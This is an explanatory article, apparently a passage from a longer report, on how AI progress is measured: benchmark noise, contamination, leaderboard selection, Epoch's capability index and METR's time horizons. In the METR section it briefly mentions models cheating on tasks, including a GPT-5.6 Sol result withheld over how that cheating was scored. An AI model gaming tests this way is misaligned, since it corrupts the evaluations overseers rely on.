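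Testers can average several runs to reduce this noise. Agentpedia's SWE-bench Verified scores, for example, are averages over five trials. In the imaginary case, five runs would cut the noise between runs from 1.0 point to about 0.4. The total standard error would fall only from 1.8 points to about 1.5, because repeating the same tasks doesn't measure how the model would do on different ones. Testers often run very expensive tests only once. Anthropic's chart comparing Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 on the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem shows a single run per model, according to Vonk.

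Small tests are easy to misread. Playtech's *Un test de programare arată cât de mult plătesc companiile pentru AI* (2026), a Romanian report, describes one that the technology publication VentureBeat ran on its own software, about 8,400 lines of code. VentureBeat put five kinds of bug into the code and gave each model three attempts at each. Fable 5.2 fixed the problem in 10 of its 15 attempts (67%) and Opus 5.5 in 9 (60%). That gap is too small to show that Fable is better, though it would look like a solid lead in a launch table. The standard error of the difference is about 18 points even if all 15 attempts are independent, and they are not, since three attempts at one bug have a lot in common. Opus also reached 10 when VentureBeat let it use its tools 100 times per attempt instead of 70, but a gain of one fix is too small to show that the extra tool use helped. The difference in cost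 was much clearer, with Fable costing about $89 in the first round and Opus $29.

By the same arithmetic, Fable 5.2's lead over Fable 5.1 on FrontierCode 2.0 is easier to believe than its lead over Opus 5.5. If the models took separate sets of tasks, about 65 tasks per model would be enough to make the 16.7-point lead over Fable 5.1 statistically convincing. The 3.6-point lead over Opus 5.5 would require nearly 1,500 per model. Giving the models the same tasks would reduce both numbers, but the number needed for the smaller lead would still be many times larger.

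Anthropic's launch table has no margins of error. Outside testers do better, and Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives a margin for most of that model's scores, up to 5.9 points either way. But one score, 63.33%, has a margin of zero, which cannot include the uncertainty from the choice of tasks. Companies may also be quicker to blame chance when a result is disappointing. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic blamed noise in its system card for a drop from 68% to 64% on PhysicianBench, a medical test. That is plausible, but Anthropic should then be equally doubtful of a four-point rise on a test of the same size.

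Even a gain measured on a large sample can be hard to interpret. In Anthropic's CVE Rediscovery test, models look for 1,829 already published software vulnerabilities. Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% and Opus 5.5 found 81.3%. With so many tasks, the standard error of the difference is only about 1.2 points, so luck cannot explain the 8.3-point gap. But Mowshowitz notes that the lead shrinks when the number of reports a model may submit is limited. Some of the gap may therefore come from Mythos reporting more suspected bugs, rather than from better judgement about each one.

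When Anthropic presented Mythos Preview in April as a huge advance in cybersecurity, sceptics replied that GPT-5.5 matched it on a range of benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) collected the public evidence on the dispute. Most announced gains don't get this kind of review.

### Percentage points and failure rates

The vulnerability test also shows that one result can be described accurately in several ways. Opus 5.5 missed 18.7% of the vulnerabilities, and Mythos 5.2 missed 10.4%. Mythos 5.2 therefore scored 8.3 percentage points higher, found 10.2% more vulnerabilities (the figure that Help Net Security reports), and missed 44% fewer. A company that wants to impress people can choose among the three figures.

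Failure rates are usually the better measure when scores are high. A rise from 50% to 52% removes one failure in 25, while a rise from 96% to 98% removes half of them. Both are gains of two points, but someone who has to correct the model's mistakes would notice only the second. Small gains matter even more when a job has many steps. A model that gets each of ten independent steps right 90% of the time finishes the whole job without a mistake about 35% of the time. At 95% per step, that rises to about 60%, and at 99%, to about 90%.

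When scores are very low, the change in failures is almost useless as a measure of progress, and the change in successes is more informative. On the Legal Agent Benchmark, the best Claude score rose from 6.4% to 7.2% with Fable 5.2, which increased successes by an eighth but cut failures by less than 1%. On the Remote Labor Index, which consists of real freelance jobs, Fable 5.2 completed 41.3%, compared with 17.9% for Fable 5.1. Successes more than doubled and failures fell by 29%, so both measures show a big improvement.

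### How a benchmark wears out

Failure rates become misleading near the top of a benchmark if some of the remaining failures come from errors in the benchmark itself. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam from 2020 covering subjects from history to genetics, is a well-documented case. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports scores of 43.9% for GPT-3, 86.4% for GPT-4, 88.7% for GPT-4o and 90.2% for GPT-4.1. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model cannot legitimately score much above 93%. From GPT-4o to GPT-4.1, the failure rate fell by 13%. If we exclude the faulty questions and assume both models failed all of them, it fell by 31%. But with so little room left for improvement, Lee judges that the differences between leading models could be random noise. The benchmark had saturated, and companies stopped reporting scores on it.

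SWE-bench Verified stopped being useful for more complicated reasons. It has 500 real problems from open-source software projects. A model gets the code as it was before a programmer fixed the problem and has to write its own fix, which automatic tests then check. For a long time, nearly every developer used it as the coding score in its announcements. In February 2026 OpenAI, which had helped create the benchmark, said it had lost its value. Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

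The first of these faults, contamination, arises because the original fixes have been on the public web for years and can easily end up in the training data. A model that has memorized a fix will pass, even if it could not have solved the problem otherwise. Contamination can also produce false progress, because a newer version may have trained on more pages that discuss the problems. Faulty tests mostly hide progress instead. For example, a test might require a function name that the problem description never mentions, and fail a correct solution that uses another name.

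The two faults together make very high scores suspicious. OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved reliably, and found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them, about 82 problems. By Agentpedia's figures, Fable 5 later scored 95.0%, failing only about 25 of the 500 problems, so it must have passed at least 57 that OpenAI considered flawed. Some flaws make a problem unfair but not impossible, and a strong model may guess what the original programmer did. An obvious alternative is that the model remembered the solutions, and the score alone is not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

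This is why a result can be statistically significant and still be weak evidence of ability. Opus 4.8 scored 88.6% on the same test. Fable 5's gain of 6.4 points is more than three standard errors, and the failure rate fell by more than half. Fable 5 is probably the better programmer, but the more trustworthy evidence is its 80.0% to 69.2% lead over Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro, which has harder tasks and fewer public solutions.

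New tasks are the surest protection against contamination. Anthropic tested Mythos Preview on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, which took place after the model's training data ended. It scored 97.6%, against 42.3% for Opus 4.6 and 95.2% for GPT-5.4, according to hugobowne's *Section 6* (2026), a summary of the April system card. But three AI models marked the proofs, and two of them were Anthropic's own. The third, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, agreed on 58 of 60 solutions. Biased marking therefore cannot explain the 55-point gain over Opus 4.6, but two disputed solutions are enough to put the 2.4-point lead over GPT-5.4 in doubt.

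FrontierCode has taken over much of SWE-bench Verified's role. The coding company Cognition launched the second edition in October 2026. Like the older test, it has models change real open-source projects, but it grades each change on whether the project's maintainer would accept it. Working code can fail if it is badly written or breaks the project's conventions. Digital Applied says the first edition's grading combined hidden tests with checks for bad coding habits.

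Fable 5.2 scores 49.1% on FrontierCode 2.0, near the middle of the scale, where an improvement in the model is likely to show up as a clear change in the score. Scores may not stay in that range for long, as the best Fable score rose by more than half between versions 5.1 and 5.2, released about two months apart. Scores have also risen quickly on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions meant to replace tests like MMLU. The best score at its release in early 2025 was 13.4%, according to Lee, and Fable 5.2 now gets 74.2%, although it was allowed to use tools.

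When a benchmark changes edition, its old scores become much less useful for measuring progress. Fable 5 scored 29.3% in June on the Diamond subset of the first FrontierCode, while Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on the new edition, so the 20-point difference does not measure five months of progress. Measuring that progress requires running Fable 5 on the new edition too.

### Leaderboards built on people's preferences

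Many tasks have no correct answer that software can check, so some testers ask which of two answers is better. The best-known example is LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, which researchers at Berkeley started in 2023. A visitor types in a request, gets answers from two unnamed models and votes for one. The site uses millions of these votes to calculate a rating for each model, similar to a chess player's Elo rating.

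Only the differences between ratings matter. On the usual scale, a model rated d points higher should win a share of 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) of its comparisons, excluding ties, so a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time. Anthropic's launch table includes such ratings for one test of knowledge work, AA-Briefcase, in which a judge compares finished pieces of work. Opus 5.5 leads Fable 5.2 by 1800 to 1785, so it should win about 52% of the time. When the work is scored against a fixed checklist instead, Fable 5.2 leads by 66.1% to 61.2%.

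Preference ratings don't saturate the way ordinary benchmarks do, because there is no maximum score and visitors keep bringing new requests. But people vote for whatever they like, including length, neat formatting and a friendly tone, and developers can train for that. In April 2025 Meta announced Llama 4 Maverick with a rating that put it second on LMArena. The rating belonged to an experimental version tuned for conversation, which Meta had not released. The version people could download ranked around 32nd when the site tested it.

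Later that month, Singh and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the problem went well beyond one model. LMArena let some developers test many versions privately and publish only the one they chose, and the researchers counted 27 private versions from Meta in the run-up to Llama 4. Publishing only the highest-scoring of 27 equally good versions can still raise the reported score, on average to about two standard errors above the version's true level. When the researchers tested two identical copies of one model, the ratings were far enough apart for other models to rank between them. They also found that the large companies received far more of the site's voting data, which those companies could use to train models to win votes.

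LMArena's operators replied that any developer could submit models for private testing, that they had described the policy publicly, and that a company that tests more is not treating others unfairly. They disputed some of the paper's figures and its simulations. They also argued that luck matters little in the long run, since a released model keeps collecting new votes, which correct a rating inflated by luck. They said that Meta had not followed the policy as they understood it, and they tightened the rules.

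Their point about new votes is a good answer to the problem of luck, provided that readers wait for the votes. The rating in a launch announcement is the most likely to be too high, because the developer may have picked the version for its early score. New votes do not help if the developer picked a version for a style that voters like, because the next voters will like it too. LMArena also publishes ratings that adjust for length and formatting, which removes part of that advantage. If the newer version still rates higher after that adjustment and several weeks of new votes, that is fairly good evidence that people prefer its answers. It is much weaker evidence that the answers are more often correct, since many voters cannot check them.

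## How can models released years apart be put on one scale?

A benchmark can't separate two models well if both fail, or both pass, nearly all of its tasks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) gives an example of each case. OpenAI's early models GPT and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, although GPT-2 was much more capable. OpenAI's later models o1 and o3 would probably both get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, an older test of common sense. Epoch AI estimates that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, so a chart of progress since GPT-4 can't rely on a single benchmark.

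But the useful lives of different benchmarks overlap, and many models have scores on both an older benchmark and a newer one. Ho and colleagues, a team from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, used those models to link the benchmarks. Google DeepMind paid for the work, and Epoch AI runs the resulting index, the ECI, as its own product.

### Linking models that never took the same test

The method gives each model one number for its ability, C. Each benchmark gets two numbers, a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score of a model on a benchmark is then

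1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

This is an S-shaped curve. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The score is near 0% far below that point and near 100% far above it. The slope is how fast the score rises with ability in between. A benchmark whose tasks are all about equally hard has a steep slope, because a model that can do some of them needs only a little more ability to do nearly all of them. A mix of easy and hard tasks gives a gentler slope, so the benchmark stays useful for longer.

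Suppose that three imaginary models have taken two tests, both with a slope of 1:

| Model | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 50% | – |
| Middle | 88% | 12% |
| New | – | 73% |

By the same formula, a model that scores p has an ability ln(p/(1 − p)) above the test's difficulty. For Old that is ln(1), or 0, so its ability equals the difficulty of the easy test. If we call that level 0, Middle's 88% on the easy test puts it at about 2. Middle's 12% on the hard test puts it 2 below that test's difficulty, so the hard test's difficulty is 4. New is 1 above that, at 5.

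New is therefore 5 units above Old, although they took no test in common. Giving both models the same test would not have helped much. By the formula, Old would score about 2% on the hard test and New about 99% on the easy one, and near 0% or 100% a small error in the score causes a large error in the estimated ability.

The example assumes that both slopes are 1, but in practice the slopes have to be estimated from the data too. If the hard test had a slope of 2, the same two scores would put New only 1.5 units above Middle, not 3. To estimate the hard test's slope, we need another model that took both tests. Suppose this model gets 95% on the easy test, which puts it one unit above Middle. If it gets 27% on the hard test, the slope there is also 1, but if it gets 50%, the slope is 2.

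The founding paper did this for 179 models and 38 benchmarks at once. The team had scores for 1,324 of the 6,802 possible model-benchmark pairs, about a fifth, and used a computer to find the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduced those scores. The calculation didn't use release dates, so it didn't force newer models to come out ahead. Epoch AI now uses 41 benchmarks, and a model needs results on at least four of them to get a score.

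The links are reliable only if the scores behind them are. Some scores come from Epoch's own tests, which use consistent set-ups, and others come from outside leaderboards or from the developers, who may report only their best results. Few models do well on the newest benchmarks yet, so most of the data for them lie on the flat part of the curve, and Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates how hard these benchmarks are.

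### Why a score of 150 means nothing by itself

Adding 100 to every ability and every difficulty would not change the predicted scores, because the formula uses only the difference C − D. Doubling every ability and difficulty while halving every slope would not change them either. The scale's zero point and unit are therefore arbitrary. The paper set WinoGrande's difficulty at 0 and its slope at 1. For the public index, Epoch AI instead set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

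Converting the paper's scores to Epoch's scale is like converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1.81 in the paper and GPT-5 scored 2.65. That difference of 0.84 units became 20 points on Epoch's scale, or about 24 points per unit. GPT-4's score of 1.60 in the paper converts to 125. Epoch's September 2026 table lists it at 126.2, after almost a year of new data.

This is why "twice the score" is meaningless. MPT-30B, a small model from 2023, has an ECI of exactly 100 in the September table, so GPT-5 might look 1.5 times as capable. If Epoch had chosen 30 and 50 as its anchors, MPT-30B would score 0 and the ratio would be undefined.

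Differences on the scale are meaningful because, on any one benchmark, a rise of a given number of points always multiplies the odds of success (successes per failure) by the same factor. A rise from 100 to 110 therefore has the same effect on the odds as one from 140 to 150, though it may not be equally useful. In the example above, one more unit of ability takes a model from 50% to 73% on a test, but a model already at 95% gains only three percentage points.

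Scores can also change after publication, because Epoch AI refits all of them whenever it adds results. A model's score can therefore change even if the model hasn't been changed or retested. Gemini 3 Pro had 154.0 in an earlier Epoch AI table and 153.1 in September. The changes can be larger near the top. GPT-5.5 Pro rose from 159.4 in another Epoch AI table to 161.7 in September, while the ordinary GPT-5.5 rose only from 158.2 to 158.7, so the Pro version's lead grew from about 1 point to 3. If one model's score comes from a spring table and another's from an autumn table, the difference between them may be due to the refit.

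### The record line, and the size of its steps

Epoch AI drew a straight line through the 13 reasoning models that set a record between September 2024 and June 2026, and found a rise of 14 points a year. A second line, through the ten non-reasoning models that set records from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025, rises by 6 points a year. The reasoning models also started with a jump, as OpenAI's o1-mini scored 6.6 points above the best earlier model, about a year's progress at the old rate.

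The straight line fits well. No record lies more than about 2.2 points from it, and the farthest is GPT-5 Pro, which was below it. The individual steps look much less orderly:

| Record | ECI | Step | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 136.64 | – | 132.97–138.02 |
| o1 | 142.67 | 6.03 | 140.92–143.72 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 144.63 | 1.96 | 142.62–147.29 |
| o3 | 147.06 | 2.43 | 145.34–148.51 |
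| o3-pro | 147.51 | 0.45 | 145.97–151.30 |
| GPT-5 | 150.00 | 2.49 | fixed |
| GPT-5 Pro | 150.29 | 0.29 | 148.88–152.47 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 153.06 | 2.77 | 151.28–155.05 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 155.07 | 2.01 | 153.04–157.24 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 156.22 | 1.15 | 153.70–159.65 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 158.55 | 2.33 | 156.10–161.24 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.71 | 3.16 | 158.95–164.88 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 162.48 | 0.77 | 159.33–165.76 |

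The record rose by 25.8 points in 12 steps from o1-mini to Fable 5, an average of about 2.2 points per step. Fable 5's interval extends about 3.2 points in each direction, so a typical step is smaller than the uncertainty in a single recent score. After the step from o1-mini to o1, every new record's interval overlaps the previous one's or includes GPT-5's score, which is fixed at 150.

If the errors in two recent scores were independent, the 90% interval for their difference would extend about 4.5 points each way. A 2.2-point step is about half that. At 14 points a year, the frontier moves 4.5 points in about four months, so record-setters four months apart usually differ by more than this margin, but consecutive record-setters often don't.

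This probably makes the steps look more doubtful than they are. Recent models take many of the same tests, so an error in a test's estimated difficulty moves both scores the same way and partly cancels out in the difference. Two separate intervals don't show this cancellation. In 2026 Epoch changed the ECI to a Bayesian model, which estimates how plausible each set of abilities and difficulties is given the data. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) gives direct comparisons between models as one reason for the change.

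The rise over the whole period does not depend on such details. Even with o1-mini at the top of its interval and Fable 5 at the bottom of its own, Fable 5 would still lead by 21 points. The scores are strong evidence for claim (a), that the best available model keeps getting better, when compared over two years, but weak evidence when compared from one release to the next.

The line ends at Fable 5, but the top score has kept rising. In October, Gemini 4 Argon tied with Fable 5.1 at 166, while Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared first place, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. Fable 5.2 then reached 174, as Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported on November 11. Epoch's line, extended to that week, gives about 168, with a 90% prediction interval from 164 to 174, so Fable 5.2 is at the top of the interval. Part of the gap may come from refitting,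 since Epoch fitted the line to September's data. But Fable 5.2's eight-point gain over Fable 5.1, released about two months earlier, is too large to be ordinary measurement error.

### What happens to an average when its tests change

The best-known alternative to the ECI is the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a weighted average. The current version has nine tests in four equally weighted categories: knowledge work, coding, science and general. FrontierCode 2.0 counts for 15% of the index, so a model that gains ten points on it gains 1.5 points on the index.

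An average like this is easy to understand, and Artificial Analysis runs the tests itself under standard conditions. But the average doesn't account for how hard each test is. Once every leading model gets about 95% on a test that counts for 10%, the test adds about 9.5 points to each score and no longer helps rank the models. Artificial Analysis then has to replace it with a harder test, and the scores fall. In January 2026 the top score dropped from 73 to 50, which VentureBeat described as restoring headroom.

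Artificial Analysis then released four more versions between June and September, from v4.1 to v4.3. The scores below are for the same models under successive versions of the index, from Artificial Analysis and from TRT Haber's *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı*, a Turkish news report:

| Model | v4.1 (June) | v4.1.1 (August) | v4.2 (September) | v4.3 (September) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 60 | – | – | 50 |
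| Opus 5 | – | 63 | – | 51 |
| Fable 5.1 | – | 66 | 57 | 53 |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 61 | 55 | 53 |

Fable 5.1's score fell 13 points in about a week, although the model hadn't changed. A chart of the top scores as Artificial Analysis published them would make AI appear to get suddenly worse in January and again in September.

There is no simple correction, because the models' scores fell by different amounts. GPT-6 Astra lost eight points and Fable 5.1 lost more, which erased Fable's five-point lead. The likely reason is the choice of new tests. Version 4.3 introduced a harder test of computer terminal work and a test of business workflows, and TRT Haber reports that Astra was stronger at both.

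Artificial Analysis had good reasons for the changes. In its September 4 announcement (2026), it wrote that leading models had saturated GPQA Diamond, a science test. It also doubled the weight of tests with unpublished material to 40%, to make it harder for developers to train for the tests. It had held back updates during several big launches to keep the index stable. But even a small change can move a score. According to the company's August note (2026), most scores moved by less than a point when it replaced the AI models that grade some of the answers, but Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7 points.

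By October, Artificial Analysis had dropped five of the nine tests in the June version (2026) and replaced the other four with newer editions or harder subsets. The average is still useful for comparing models now on sale, as long as all the scores come from one version. It is a poor way to follow progress over years unless Artificial Analysis retests the old models each time, and many never get a new score. Of the 110 models in the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka's gallery of model designs (2026), only 15 had a total under the new version on November 2.

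The ECI handles new tests better because it estimates their difficulty and keeps the old results, but it still depends on which tests Epoch includes. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its influence without changing the questions. They also think their selection leans towards maths and reasoning.

### Is there one ability to measure?

Both indexes reduce a model to one number, although models are good at different things. When Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied at 53, Fable was better at knowledge work and scientific computing. Raschka gives a more lopsided example, Mistral Large 4. Its total of 26 is close to the average of its category scores, which are 41 for knowledge work, 32 for general, 19 for coding and 13 for science, so the total is of very little use to someone choosing a model for laboratory work.

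The ECI's formula is based on the assumption that one number is enough to describe a model's ability, and Ho and colleagues checked how well that number predicts actual scores. On average, it accounted for 81% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 40 results, and 71% on those with more than 25. That is a lot for one number per model, though the team had already used most of these scores to fit the abilities.

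A more independent check used METR's time horizons, which measure how long a task a model can finish and were not included in the fit. The single ability accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of these horizons. For individual benchmarks with enough data, the median was 62%.

But the errors in the predictions follow a pattern. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, the coding test, and several did worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Gemini models tended to do the opposite. Greg Burnham of Epoch, whose analysis Ho and colleagues cite, found that two separate factors were enough to explain most of the differences in scores. One was roughly the general ability that the ECI measures. He called the other "Claudiness", meaning being good at coding but bad at vision and maths. Epoch now also publishes separate indexes for maths, software engineering and cybersecurity,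 so a model can score, for example, 160 in maths and 155 overall.

A strong general factor does not prove that models have a single underlying ability. Developers have made each generation bigger and trained it on more of everything, which would raise maths, coding and reading scores together even if the skills were unrelated. This hardly matters for measuring progress, because a gap as large as the 36 points between GPT-4 and Fable 5 shows up in almost any mix of tests. It matters much more when comparing two rivals released in the same month, because a general lead of one or two points can easily be smaller than the differences between their particular strengths.

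Some weaknesses may not appear in either index. GPT-6.2 Astra has top scores on several benchmarks, but Mowshowitz wrote in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that the model has extreme difficulty working out what the user wanted, and that most of the feedback had been negative. Epoch would miss this however many subjects it split the ECI into, unless one of its benchmarks gave models the kind of vague request that people type.

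## What does the length of tasks AI can finish show about the pace?

A gain of 14 ECI points a year is hard to picture because the points have no meaning outside the index. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, measures models in minutes and hours instead. It rates each task by how long a skilled person takes to do it, then estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., March 2025) introduced this measure, called the 50% time horizon.

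METR's chart of time horizons against release dates has become one of the most shared pictures of AI progress, and people often misread it. According to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, many took the study as confirmation that AI able to replace most workers would arrive within five years. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) reports that company bosses have changed strategy because of the chart. The chart measures how fast models are improving at one kind of task, not how many jobs AI can displace.

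### From a stopwatch to a time horizon

METR's suite has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person a few seconds and the longest more than eight hours. Each task comes with written instructions and a program that scores the result.

METR first pays professionals to do the tasks as fast as they can. Each task typically gets about four attempts, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a reanalysis of METR's data by two Berkeley statisticians. METR takes the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, so one very slow person has less influence than in an ordinary average. For times of one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours. For the 29% of tasks that had no valid timings, for example because too few people succeeded, METR used an expert's estimate.

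The models then attempt the same tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that each model gets a harness with tools and runs six times on every task, up to a limit on time and text. Reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating. METR then fits a curve to the successes and failures:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = β(log₂ h − log₂ t)

Here p is the chance of success, t is how long the task takes a person, h is the model's 50% time horizon and β is the slope. When t equals h, the right side is zero and p is 50%. Each doubling of t lowers the log odds of success (the left side) by β. This is the same S-shaped curve as the ECI's, with the logarithm of h as the model's ability and the logarithm of t as the task's difficulty. The ECI estimates difficulty from the models' own scores, whereas METR bases it on how long tasks take people.

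GPT-5's first published figures are enough to draw the whole curve. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, gave them as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. At 80%, the odds are 4 to 1, and ln 4 is 1.39. Going from 25 minutes to 137 minutes takes 2.45 doublings, so the slope is 1.39/2.45, or about 0.565. An eight-hour task is another 1.81 doublings above 137 minutes. The logarithm of the odds is therefore −1.81 × 0.565, or −1.02, which means a success rate of about 26%. The same calculation gives these predictions for other lengths:

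| Human time for the task | GPT-5's predicted success |
|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 99% |
| 4 minutes | 95% |
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 66% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 26% |
| 40 hours | 9% |

In the table, success falls gradually as tasks get longer, though the first and last rows are extrapolations. GPT-5 had a fair chance of finishing tasks several times longer than its horizon, but it failed one in five of the 25-minute tasks.

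### What a two-hour horizon means

A two-hour horizon refers to how long a person would need for a task. The most common mistake is to read it as how long the model can work on its own. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write the code in one go. A model can also run for much longer than its horizon. Fable 5.2's subagents worked on their prototype operating system for eight days, but that was running time for more than a thousand agents, so it can't be compared with a horizon.

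METR doesn't count many small jobs as one long task. It treats a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could do them in parallel. Its long tasks are more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals a new problem.

GPT-5's 50% success rate on two-hour tasks is an average across tasks, so trying again after a failure helps less than it would if every task had an even chance of success. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it solved those mixed tasks half the time, five attempts at every task would raise the share solved from 50% to only about 66%, compared with 97% if it had an even chance on every task.

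The human times come from METR's contractors, who are skilled and have about five years of experience on average but, unlike typical employees, have never seen the project before. METR compares them to new hires or freelancers, and thinks their times probably overstate how long an expert who does such work every day would take.

### Why the doubling time fell from seven months to four

The original study found that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. An exponential curve fitted the data much better than a straight line did. In January 2026 METR released a new version of the measure, Time Horizon 1.1, with a faster trend. It had added 73 tasks, removed 15 and corrected 53, and had moved to different software for running the tests. The doubling time depends on both the version and the starting year:

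| Models released since | Original tasks | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The first row could hardly have changed much, because METR reused its old results for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. It retested only 14 of the 33 models. Some of the others were no longer available, and some had never been close to the frontier.

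The drop from the original seven months to the new 89 days reflects both a later start date and the new version of the tasks. Most of the difference comes from the later start. On the original tasks, moving the start from 2019 to 2024 cuts the doubling time from 196 days to 109, and the new version cuts it by another 20 days. The two changes contribute about equally to the 131-day figure, with the later start accounting for 31 days of the reduction and the new version for 34.

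The new version gives a faster trend because it lowered the scores of old models and raised those of recent ones. The score of one GPT-4 version fell by 35% and that of another by 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55% and Claude Opus 4.5's by 11%, though the models themselves had not changed. The original GPT-4 of March 2023 went from 5.4 minutes to 3.5, and Opus 4.5, released 986 days later, went from 289 minutes to 320. Between those two models alone, the doubling time drops from 172 days to 151, and about four fifths of the drop comes from GPT-4's lower score.

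METR attributes the changes mainly to the new tasks and to chance, and less to the new software. It thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, so the two versions measure slightly different things. The 95% confidence interval for the 131-day figure is 107 to 161 days, which ends just below the old estimate of 165. But the old interval, 129 to 211 days, includes 131, so the revision is weak evidence that the first estimate was wrong.

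Small differences in doubling time become large differences in growth over a year. The horizon grows 3.6-fold in a year if it doubles every 196 days, about sevenfold at 131 days, and about seventeenfold at 89 days. The LessWrong post *METR time horizons now 10x year* estimates roughly tenfold a year for recent models, or a doubling every 110 days. The Time Horizon 1.1 data included only 11 record-setting models, and even fewer since 2024, so there is little evidence to support a forecast that depends on whether growth is tenfold or seventeenfold.

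Equal steps in human time may not be equal steps in difficulty either. Nguyen and Fithian estimated from the data how hard tasks of each length are for AI, and found that difficulty barely increases between 2 and 30 minutes. A model therefore needs much less improvement to go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. GPT-4 was within that flat range in 2023, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at 60 minutes, was past it by early 2025. The faster trends since 2023 and 2024 therefore begin with growth that took little improvement. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that the horizon has grown exponentially, but their result means that the steps since early 2025 took more improvement than the same multiples did before.

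### Where the measure ran out

METR can locate a model's 50% point only if it has enough tasks that the model fails. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that most of the tasks behind the original estimates took people eight hours or less. Time Horizon 1.1 raised the number of longer tasks from 14 to 31, which helped for a while. The upper end of Opus 4.5's confidence interval fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times its estimated horizon.

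Claude Opus 4.6 was released in February 2026. Lee reported that METR estimated its horizon at 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. The ends of that interval are 3.7 doublings apart, or about 16 months of progress at 131 days per doubling, so the estimate is too imprecise to show whether Opus 4.6 was ahead of the trend or behind it. Starting from Opus 4.5's 5 hours 20 minutes, the trend predicts just under 8 hours for the date of Opus 4.6's release. That is well inside the interval, so the sudden acceleration suggested by the central estimate of 12 hours may not be real.

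In May, METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon at 16 hours or more, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. It warned on the chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* describes the excitement that followed on social media, including talk of AI "taking off". But the result partly reflected the limits of the test. When a model solves nearly everything in the suite, its horizon is somewhere beyond the longest tasks, and the estimate of how far beyond depends on a few failures and the assumed shape of the curve.

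The chart also omits some recent models. After adding Mythos Preview, METR still listed Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 among those without a time horizon, and it warns readers not to treat its figures as a complete record of the most capable models. In June, METR (2026) declined to endorse any figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the result depended too heavily on how METR scored the model's cheating.

Longer tasks would raise the ceiling, but they are expensive to make. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist work and easily cost more than a million dollars, not including the cost of designing the tasks. If models keep doubling their horizon every four months, they would outgrow the new set soon after the old one, since 32 hours is only one doubling above 16.

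METR has also tried a measure with no fixed upper limit. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which people and an AI achieve the same improvement. The AI is better value below that budget, and people are better value above it. METR applied the measure to the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest in which volunteers try to train a small language model as fast as possible. The volunteers had cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two, and METR estimated that each further 1% reduction cost about 16 hours of human work, or $2,500.

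Six AI models each had up to $10,000 per run to speed up the training further. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, both from August 2025, made no improvement beyond random noise. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, released eight to ten months later, sped up the training by about 1% and 1.5%. Their expenditure horizons reached at most $3,300. This is progress on a problem that skilled people had already worked on many times, so easy gains were unlikely. But the test covers only one problem, and the human cost is very uncertain, so the expenditure horizon can't yet replace the time horizon as a measure of the pace.

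### METR's update of November 2026

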